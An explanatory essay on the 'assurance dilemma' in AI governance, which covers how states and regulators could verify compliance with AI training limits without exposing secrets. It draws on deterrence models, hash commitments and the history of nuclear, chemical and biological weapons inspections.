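# The assurance dilemma in AI governance: trusting compliance without full disclosure

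## What the assurance dilemma is and when an agreement can survive it

The assurance dilemma is the difficulty of knowing whether another party is keeping an agreement when proof of compliance would expose that party's secrets. In AI governance, it arises whenever one party promises to limit or test powerful AI systems and another must decide whether to believe it. Two governments might agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. A company might promise a regulator that it tests each new model for dangerous abilities before release. In both cases, the most direct proof would be to give the other side access to the data centres and records, but these contain what their owner most wants to protect.

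*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the term "assurance dilemma" to AI. It describes the dilemma as a perennial problem of diplomacy, which is how each of two adversaries can know that the other will keep its word, even when a deal benefits both. The paper gives the example of US Vice President JD Vance. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) if the risks became intolerable, Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

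To settle that doubt, Washington would need evidence from inside Chinese data centres, and Beijing would want the same from American ones. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect resistance to any scheme that sends foreign regulators or adversaries detailed information about what a chip is computing. That resistance turns a problem of trust into a dilemma. Some years earlier, arms control scholars had called this conflict the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance can also reveal information that makes the inspected party less secure.

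The phrase has another meaning in the study of coercion. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, uses "assurance dilemma" for a problem facing states that make threats. The target has to believe the coercer's promise not to punish it if it gives in, but whatever the coercer does to make the threat more credible makes that promise less credible. In AI governance, the term instead concerns evidence that a party is keeping its side of an agreement.

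### Provers, verifiers and their secrets

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which a program feeds the model large amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, name three ingredients: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialised chips that do the calculations). "Compute" also means the number of operations the chips perform. After the main training run comes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes the model's behaviour, and then inference, the use of the finished model. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training run without repeating it.

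*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, and the verifier checks. Between a developer and a regulator, the developer is always the prover, and the regulator or an outside auditor is the verifier. Between states, each government usually plays both roles at once, and as a prover it also answers for the companies on its territory.

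A developer wants to protect its weights, its training methods and its customers' data. A state wants to protect all of these for its industry, and may also run military or intelligence work on the same kind of chips. The location of chips can be sensitive too. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector would learn a great deal from finding every chip in its declared place, but that armed forces which depend on those chips will not want a rival to have the list. Baker and colleagues worry less about this, because a data centre's location is less directly useful to a competitor than a copy of the weights, and because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

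Verifiers also need to keep some information secret. If a developer can read the test questions in advance, it can prepare a model to pass them. A government that publishes its proof of a violation may reveal the spy or satellite that supplied it, and so lose a source it needs to detect later violations. A workable scheme therefore has to protect both sides' information.

### The deterrence condition

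Verification need not be certain to be useful. A party that would profit from cheating still has reason to comply as long as

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

The gain, *G*, is how much better off a party is if it cheats undetected than if it complies. The loss, *L*, is how much worse off it is if it cheats and is caught than if it cheats undetected. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed *G*/*L*.

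In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a mutual pause between two rival AI powers. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and the race resumes. Successful cheating therefore adds 0.7 to a country's payoff, and timely discovery reduces the cheater's payoff by 2.2. Gan finds that deterring cheating requires a detection chance of about 32% (0.7 / 2.2). The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan states that no evidence shows how much governments value survival and strategic control. In this model, a detection chance just high enough to deter cheating would still let a country that cheats anyway get away with it 68% of the time. A government that wants protection from violations, and not only to make them unprofitable on average, has to demand a higher chance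 of detection.

Detection also has to come before a violator can take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the weaker country starts six months behind and needs 12 months of secret development to overtake a leader that has halted. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so after a year of compliance overtaking the leader takes 8.6 months, and after two years it takes 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to notice a violation would catch one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

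The size of the violation also matters. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips with a built-in processor that could check or enforce agreed rules. They suggest that inspectors closely examine a random one in a thousand finished devices. If a factory slips 1,000 doctored devices into the supply, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a single doctored device, it is 0.1%. Sampling would probably deter an attempt to build a secret cluster out of doctored chips, but it would do little against someone who needs only one to carry a powerful model out of the system, a possibility Aarne and Petrie raise.

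The other half of the condition, the cost of being caught, gets less attention in the technical literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats detection as the endpoint and does not specify what response would deter violations. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared benefits, a return to unrestricted development and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. All of these also hurt the party that imposes them, so a prover may doubt that they will be imposed. That doubt lowers *C* in the formula, so the agreement needs a higher chance of detection.

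### The transparency-security trade-off

A prover could solve the problem of detection by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the inspectors would see other things as well. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot explain it by itself, because a state can always choose to make its arming visible.

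Their model has two states. One could build new weapons and the other watches it. In each round the watching state offers a settlement of whatever the two are quarrelling over, and the other decides whether to admit monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment costs *k* and produces the weapons with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state still notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when the other side is open to monitoring. The signal can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Compliance requires that

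*δ*(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance *λ* that the arming effort succeeds, multiplied by the value *W* of being newly armed less the value *V* of being caught and punished, minus the cost of the effort. On the left side, *S* is the surplus that the agreement creates by sparing both sides the expense of arming and conflict, and it is the largest reward on offer for compliance. The expression in front of *S* is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring catches the attempt first. The factor *δ* discounts what happens in the next round. The inequality is a fuller version of the deterrence condition, and it sets a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

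In the model, openness also improves the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspections may reveal targets, weak units or potential recruits for a coup. Past a certain level of openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. This maximum level is the security requirement, and it exists because the watching state cannot credibly promise not to misuse its access. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum level of openness is below this maximum.

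In the model, an agreement is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. The prover can then accept any degree of openness, and perfect monitoring leaves neither side weaker than it would be without an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Although Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed the United States would use the access to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The more limited inspections never convinced the outside world that the programmes had stopped, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

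Pauly reads the same history differently. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book on coercion, describes how Iraq's leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. A penalty that falls on honest and dishonest states alike adds nothing to the loss from being caught, so it does not help meet the deterrence condition. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different remedies. Better protection of secrets might have saved the inspections if leaks were the obstacle, but only a believable offer to lift the sanctions could have done so if Iraq expected punishment regardless.

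The other evidence comes from the great powers between the world wars and from the Cold War. The arms races in the three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else lies near the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect trouble where an activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and where it shares a site with other secrets. Training runs are not small, but AI data centres look unpromising on the other points, because the same chips can serve a permitted run and a forbidden one, and the same building may hold weights, customer data and government work. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection does the prover no further harm if a rival's intelligence service already knows everything the inspection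 would reveal.

### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, a prover would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and lose 40 if the verifier caught it. To deter the prover, the chance of detection then has to exceed 10/40, or 25%.

Let *t* be the level of disclosure, from 0 (the verifier sees nothing) to 1 (it sees everything), and assume for simplicity that the chance of detection equals *t*. The agreement is worth 8 to the prover before any leaks, and leaks reduce that value by 20*t*. The prover accepts as long as 20*t* is less than 8, so *t* must be below 0.40. Any *t* between 0.25 and 0.40 deters cheating and is still acceptable to the prover.

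If the same disclosure does twice the damage, the loss from leaks is 40*t* and the prover's limit falls to 8/40, or 0.20. The verifier still needs more than 0.25, so no agreement is possible, even though both parties would like one and the prover may fully intend to keep it.

| Cost of leaks | Cost of being caught | Disclosure must exceed | Disclosure must stay below | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
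| 20*t* | 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 40*t* | 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | none |
| 40*t* | 80 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.125 to 0.20 |

The last row shows that a heavier penalty can save the agreement by lowering the chance of detection needed for deterrence. This works only if the prover believes it will be penalized for violating the agreement and not for complying with it.

The other remedy is a verification method that leaks less for each unit of detection. With the original penalty of 40, an agreement is possible whenever the harm from leaks is below 32 per unit of detection, because 8/32 is exactly 0.25. A sensor that doubles both detection and leaks therefore does not make an agreement any more feasible. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology such as small satellites and AI tools for processing intelligence does not always make arms control easier, because it can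 improve espionage as well as monitoring. A device that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would nearly remove the trade-off.

The outcome in this example also depends on how much risk the verifier will accept. At a disclosure level of 0.40, a violation would still go undetected 60% of the time. A verifier that insisted on catching 90% of violations would need a disclosure level of 0.90, and the prover would agree to that only if the harm from leaks were less than about 9 per unit. Reducing residual uncertainty, the chance that a violation goes undetected despite verification, therefore requires the prover to disclose more secret information. Governments have to make a political judgement about how much residual uncertainty to tolerate.

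The room for agreement can shrink over time. Gan's model also has a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring, but its maximum comes from the expense of monitoring rather than from leaks. At the start of the pause, deterrence requires enough monitoring to detect a violation at an average rate of 0.032 findings per month, and the two countries are willing to pay for a rate of up to 0.056. The minimum rises as compute grows and the time available to respond shortens. It reaches the maximum after 18.9 months, after which the model no longer supports cooperation. Gan leaves out the security risks of transparency. Including them would lower the amount of monitoring the prover accepts and could bring that date forward.

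### Proving that no forbidden run took place

An AI agreement would mostly prohibit things, such as training runs above the limit, hidden data centres and the wide release of untested models. It is harder to prove that something doesn't exist or hasn't happened than to prove that it does or has. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues observe, but to show that it lacks one, it can only gather evidence. It may open every record of one research team's work and still be unable to show that no other team exists.

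Uranium for weapons must be enriched much more than uranium for power stations, and nuclear inspectors can measure the difference. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that computations leave no such physical trace. Chips look the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one.

The verifier does have one advantage, because compute is finite and chips are physical objects that people can count. Suppose a declared data centre holds 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they can supply 300,000 chip-days of work. If the developer declares jobs that used 285,000 chip-days and the verifier confirms them, 15,000 remain unexplained, enough to keep 500 chips busy for the month. A forbidden run that needed 2,000 chips for the whole month cannot have taken place there. As the developer accounts for more of the work, less capacity remains for anything else, and the verifier never has to search for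 the forbidden run itself.

This reasoning covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues accordingly divide verification into two goals, each with two tasks:

- **Declared uses comply.** The verifier checks that the prover really did the training or inference that it reported, and then that the models, data and code involved satisfy the rules.
- **There are no undeclared uses.** The verifier checks that the known data centres did no large unreported work, and that the prover has no large collection of chips hidden elsewhere.

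Every large use of compute obeyed the rules if all four checks succeed. But if one check is weak, the others hardly matter, because a prover that wants to cheat will do so where the risk is lowest. For example, if a scheme catches 90% of false reports about declared data centres but only 10% of hidden data centres, a prover planning a violation can use a hidden one and face a 10% chance of being caught, well below the 25% required in the illustrative calculation.

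Hidden sites may well be the weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* gives 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip) as a scale at which a hidden facility is detectable. The figure comes from a single analysis that used open sources, and it does not establish how small a detectable facility could be. Baker and colleagues set a lower threshold for "large-scale" use, at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A secret cluster of 5,000 chips could therefore be covered by the rules but be smaller than the size at which anyone has shown that detection works.

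The framework does not cover small violations, because methods that rely on samples and estimates cannot easily tell them from statistical noise, and tighter checks would intrude on ordinary users of computers. For large-scale use, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, but warn that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but will probably become verifiable after a few years of serious effort.

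### Commitments and hashes

Declarations leave room for fraud because a developer might wait to learn which records the verifier wants to see and then rewrite them. A commitment prevents this. It is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so the verifier can later check that the data has not changed. A sealed and dated envelope in a notary's safe does a similar job for paper records.

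The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-256, always returns 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3 and the rest differs too. The same input gives the same string on any computer. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string, or to work back from the string to an unknown file unless its contents are easy to guess.

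At the end of each day of a training run, a developer could hash that day's log and the current weights and send the two hashes to the verifier, while keeping the log and weights on its own machines. Months later, the verifier could ask for the log of a particular day, perhaps inside a room from which no copy can leave, and hash it again. If the new hash matches the one the developer sent, the log is the one the developer had on that day, since changing even a single character would change the hash.

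If the committed data is short, the verifier may be able to guess it. Suppose the developer commits to the number of chips it used, and the verifier knows that the number is between 1 and 10,000. The verifier can quickly hash all 10,000 numbers and see which hash matches the commitment. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the data before hashing it and keeps the string secret until it opens the commitment.

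Until then the data stays private, and the verifier learns only that some particular data exists. Both sides have to trust the hash function, which is public, so anyone can examine it. The commitment doesn't prove that the record is true. A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one, and it can run a second, secret training job without sending any hashes. To check for false logs, the verifier can use replay, which means rerunning part of the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. The commitment makes replay a fair test because the developer had to settle on its record before it knew which part the verifier would choose.

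## How nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties protected secrets

Governments were negotiating over the trade-off between transparency and security long before anyone applied it to AI. They wanted to keep missile and warhead designs, military sites and factory processes secret. Negotiators found several ways to do this, but each left governments somewhat less certain that others were complying.

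### The 1963 dispute over test inspections

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Seismographs could detect distant underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. To settle the doubtful cases, the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of the tremors in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often replied that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account of the talks.

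The United States and the Soviet Union haggled for years over the number of inspections. TIME's *world test ban chronology* lists a Soviet offer of three in August 1960, against an American proposal of 20. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev returned to the idea in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had met a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained he had said eight to ten.

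By April 1963 the Western governments were asking for seven inspections. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), also shows that Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the details for later. Kennedy and Macmillan doubted they could agree on a number until they knew how an inspection would work. Their doubt was reasonable, because seven visits under tight restrictions might expose less than three visits without any.

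Moscow preferred automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record ground movements on Soviet soil without foreign visitors. These stations would have shown the verifier only tremors. But Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the stations could not replace inspections, because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes to interpret the recordings.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Technical analysis could do little to settle the number. Suppose that seismographs left 70 tremors a year unexplained (an invented figure) and that one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have about a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. Inspectors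 would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but how much better depended on the same knowledge of Soviet earthquakes that Wiesner said was missing.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, neither government had to admit inspectors or trust the other's instruments. The treaty protected secrecy but allowed testing to continue underground, and by August the US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission were preparing a series of more powerful underground explosions.

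### Missile inspections under the INF and START treaties

A quarter of a century later, the same two governments accepted far more. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994, limited their long-range weapons.

Under both treaties, each state first declared the number, type and location of the weapons that the treaty limited, and the other checked these declarations with satellites and a quota of inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that even a dishonest state's declaration is useful because a single visit can disprove a false figure for one base, whereas the verifier would have to know about many bases to disprove a false national total. During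 visits, inspectors did little more than look, count and use a tape measure.

The host state protected its secrets by controlling the visit. It escorted the inspectors everywhere, decided how they travelled, supplied some of their equipment and examined what they brought. The inspectors could test the equipment against calibration standards, in case the host had tampered with it. At three missile assembly plants, 30 monitors from the other country lived nearby and watched the exits but never went inside, so they learned nothing about how the workers built the missiles. They checked anything leaving the plant that was big enough to hold a banned missile, and X-rayed it if measuring was not enough.

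Under START, inspectors could look at the front end of a missile to count its warheads, but the host could first put covers over them to hide their shape. Inspectors did not have to confirm that every covered object was a real warhead, because a dummy would have counted against the host's own limit. They needed to check an object only if the host said it was not nuclear, and a neutron detector was enough for that.

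The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one and looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built radiation detection equipment to tell them apart. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one. Inspectors could therefore tell which of the two types a missile was without opening it or learning the design of its warheads. Both sides had to trust the neutron counter, which was simple enough for either to test with a known source.

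Baker finds no known major failure in the INF and START systems. Verification detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile. This record would not include undiscovered violations, so it is better evidence that the methods worked than that they caught everything. The inspections also depended on relations between the two governments. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) how Russia halted inspections under New START, the successor treaty, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could still use inspections to confirm that the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

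### Authenticating a warhead without seeing its design

These treaties counted missiles and the warheads mounted on them. A treaty that also reduced the warheads in storage would create a new way to cheat, because a state required to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 100 dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that each object is a real warhead. But the measurements that would show this, such as a gamma-ray spectrum or a neutron image, also reveal how the warhead is built.

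An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. For warheads, it would consist of a radiation detector and a small computer inside a sealed case, with a green and a red light on the outside. The host places a container in front of the detector, the computer compares the radiation with agreed criteria, and one of the lights comes on. The criteria might be, for example, that the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The case blocks radio signals, and the computer erases the measurement afterwards.

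Whether each side can trust the box then depends on who built it. The host fears that it hides a transmitter or stores the spectrum for later. The inspector fears that it shows green for a dummy whenever someone sends a hidden signal. The two sides can build several identical boxes, choose one at random for the inspection and take another apart. But the inspector still can't examine the box used in the inspection, because the host won't let it leave the building once it has measured a real warhead. Random choice makes fraud risky only if the boxes can't be switched afterwards, and only if taking one apart would expose a malicious circuit. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a change to a few of them is very hard to find.

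One response is to use electronics too simple to conceal tampering. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Engineers can inspect a chip that small under a microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a future arms inspection. The method works because a radiation measurement needs very little computing, so it would not extend to a complex task.

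Physical zero-knowledge schemes go further and try not to record the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead offered for dismantling matches a template. The template is another warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described such a scheme in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes a grid of detectors behind it. Denser parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead's interior.

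To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with counts before the test. Let *N* be a total that both sides have agreed on, and let *T* be the count that the template would add at a particular detector. The host preloads *N* − *T*. If the warhead on offer adds *C*, the inspector reads

(*N* − *T*) + *C* = *N* + (*C* − *T*).

For a matching warhead, *C* equals *T* and every detector shows *N*, apart from random variation. If *N* is 1,000 and *T* is 300, the host preloads 700 counts, and a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000. A dummy made of lighter material might let 450 neutrons through, bringing the total to 1,150. The difference would be easy to detect because random variation is only about 32 counts.

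The host could cheat by preparing the detectors to match a dummy warhead. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, which it claims are identical, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead presented for inspection. A host that has matched one set to a dummy succeeds only if the coin toss puts that set behind the dummy. After five rounds with fresh detectors, its chance of success is 1 in 32.

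Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged steel and aluminium cubes in different patterns and sent high-energy neutrons through them. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when a neutron hits them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could tell matching patterns from different ones without seeing the patterns.

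Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT published an experiment in 2018 that used a different method. A beam of high-energy photons made particular isotopes in a test object emit radiation at characteristic energies. The radiation then reached a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The inspector saw the combined signal from the object and foil and could not work out what each had contributed, but could compare it with the signal from the template and the same foil. The experiment distinguished stand-ins containing depleted uranium from hoaxes in which lead replaced the uranium.

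Both experiments used stand-ins, and neither shows that two rival governments would accept the method for a real warhead. A match also doesn't prove that a warhead is genuine if the template is fake. The method protects the design only when the objects match. If someone places a genuine warhead at a slight angle, *C* − *T* is no longer zero, and the pattern of differences reveals some of the design.

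### Why chemical plants admitted inspectors and biotechnology laboratories did not

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended intrusive inspection to private industry. Its negotiators wanted to verify that thousands of civilian plants were not making weapons, but many plants held trade secrets, and some made chemicals for other military uses. They chose managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits. Inspectors can enter any site, but the host may lock data and equipment in safes and cover sensitive machinery.

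Under managed access, an inspector might take a sample to test for a banned chemical without seeing the control settings that make the plant profitable. Both sides have to trust the laboratory analysis and the inspectors' discretion, and the inspector has to accept that whatever is shrouded is irrelevant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, can also carry out a challenge inspection when one member accuses another. No member requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is little evidence of how managed access would work against a member determined to cheat. Wasil and colleagues note that Syria used chemical weapons while a member and failed to cooperate with the organisation, which responded by suspending some of Syria's rights.

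The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without any inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this partly to American assumptions about Soviet motives. The United States saw little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to end its own programme, so it thought the Soviet Union would gain little from cheating. By that reasoning, even a low chance of detection would satisfy the deterrence condition. But the Soviet Union ran a large programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

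Governments later tried to add inspections through a protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information, and the effort finally failed in 2002, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Daley says the parties also disagreed over export controls and research into defences against biological attack, so commercial secrecy was only one of the obstacles.

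Vaynman and Volpe try to explain such differences with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. When it is low, verification needs closer inspection. After the First World War, for example, Allied inspectors in Germany were told to separate machines for making weapons from general machinery, but many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. The second variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. When it is high, inspectors checking one thing also see many others. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because verification then requires close access that is also very risky to grant.

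Chemicals and modern biotechnology score the same on these variables. In both, observers can hardly tell military from civilian work. Both are deeply integrated into civilian industry, while only a few specialised military units have the weapons. The variables explain why both treaties needed intrusive inspections and why industry objected, but not why only the chemical treaty got inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the different outcomes to the industries themselves. Chemical companies already reported to domestic regulators and admitted their inspectors, and they helped the negotiators design procedures to protect proprietary information. Their technology was also mature by the 1990s, so a visitor could learn little that competitors did not already know. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries that they guarded closely, and they strongly opposed inspections. The explanation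 is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe developed it from two cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the cases support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

AI data centres do badly on both variables. Vaynman and Volpe leave components and production equipment out of their main study of 24 weapons technologies, but an illustrative table rates semiconductors and high-performance computers low in distinguishability and high in integration. No international agreement limits either technology. Vaynman and Volpe warn against reading much into the lack of agreements, because governments had little to gain from restraint.

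Daley is somewhat more hopeful and places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A building with thousands of advanced chips needs a great deal of power and cooling and, like a missile silo, is hard to disguise. But the same chips can do civilian and military work, so outside observers need close access to identify how they are being used.

AI today is closer to biotechnology than to chemicals on the two points that separated those industries. Its methods are new and valuable, and its companies have had much less experience with government inspectors than chemical manufacturers had by the 1990s. Routine domestic inspection could change the second point by giving AI companies and regulators practice in managing access before a treaty required it.

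### Scoring 31 agreements

At a two-day research sprint in April 2026, a team used the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to ask whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access for inspectors
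- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically or can be delayed and refused
- provisions on satellites and other national means of observation
- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the greatest weight (2.0 each), followed by automatic triggers and coverage of phases (1.5 each).

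| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there are large exceptions. Biological weapons can kill on a vast scale, but their treaty scores only about a third as high as START I. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. Washington and Moscow had similar forces and similar reasons to demand rigorous verification from each other, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous. The Iran deal's high score fits this explanation less well, since six powers negotiated it with one much weaker state.

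For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events more readily than deep access to models, training data or the whole development process. The scores give this expectation only limited support, because the team chose the weights, and users can change them in its online tool and get a different ranking. More importantly, the score measures how much verification an agreement provides for, not how many violations inspectors caught or how many secrets they took away, which are the two quantities in the assurance dilemma.

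### The IAEA's record and the limits of the nuclear analogy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not make them, has the longest experience with secrets at civilian sites. States tell the agency how much nuclear material they have and where, and give it the floor plans of their facilities. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, then seal containers and install cameras so they can visit less often.

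Governments worried from the start that inspections would leak secrets. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would send inspectors through the IAEA to spy on Western nuclear industry. The agency's standard agreement therefore requires it to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. Still, in 2012 hackers published nuclear experts' contact details that they had taken from an old IAEA server, and Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of passing on confidential information, without publicly proving it. Nearly all states have nevertheless continued to admit inspectors. This shows that they find the risk tolerable, but not that nothing leaks, because a successful spy would leave no public evidence.

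The agency's more serious failures involved undeclared sites. Baker reports that the agency's early system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed them, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to visit other locations, and Baker knows of no major failure where these powers apply. An AI agreement would have the same weakness as the early system if it checked declared data centres carefully but had no way to look for undeclared compute.

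Once nuclear inspectors reach a suspicious site, they can look for physical evidence. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and making enough of either in weapons-usable form is the hardest step towards a bomb. An inspector can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles that the host cannot explain. A computation leaves no comparable trace on a chip. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but that no such measurement can establish in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

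Nuclear inspectors can also use the material to measure breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for a weapon after deciding to break the rules. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might take. If a state starts with none and its centrifuges can produce 2.5 kilograms a month, its breakout time is ten months. Because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, negotiators can bargain over breakout time. In the 2015 deal with Iran, they aimed to keep it at a year or more.

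Nobody can do this reliably for AI. There is no agreed amount of compute, equivalent to the 25 kilograms, at which a model becomes dangerous. The rate of progress is also uncertain. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a certain ability, a hidden cluster that would have taken ten months takes five, and inspectors who count chips would not detect the change. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities without another training run if it uses more compute to answer each question. The 12 months of secret development in Gan's model of a mutual pause is therefore an assumption, and inspectors would have no way to measure the real figure.

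Baker still considers the nuclear experience encouraging, provided researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the work done on them. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones. An AI agreement could also start with a limited system, and governments could close its gaps when they have the will to do so. They would probably have less time, since nuclear weapons developed over decades while AI systems can change considerably during a single negotiation.

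## What outside evaluators and auditors see inside AI companies

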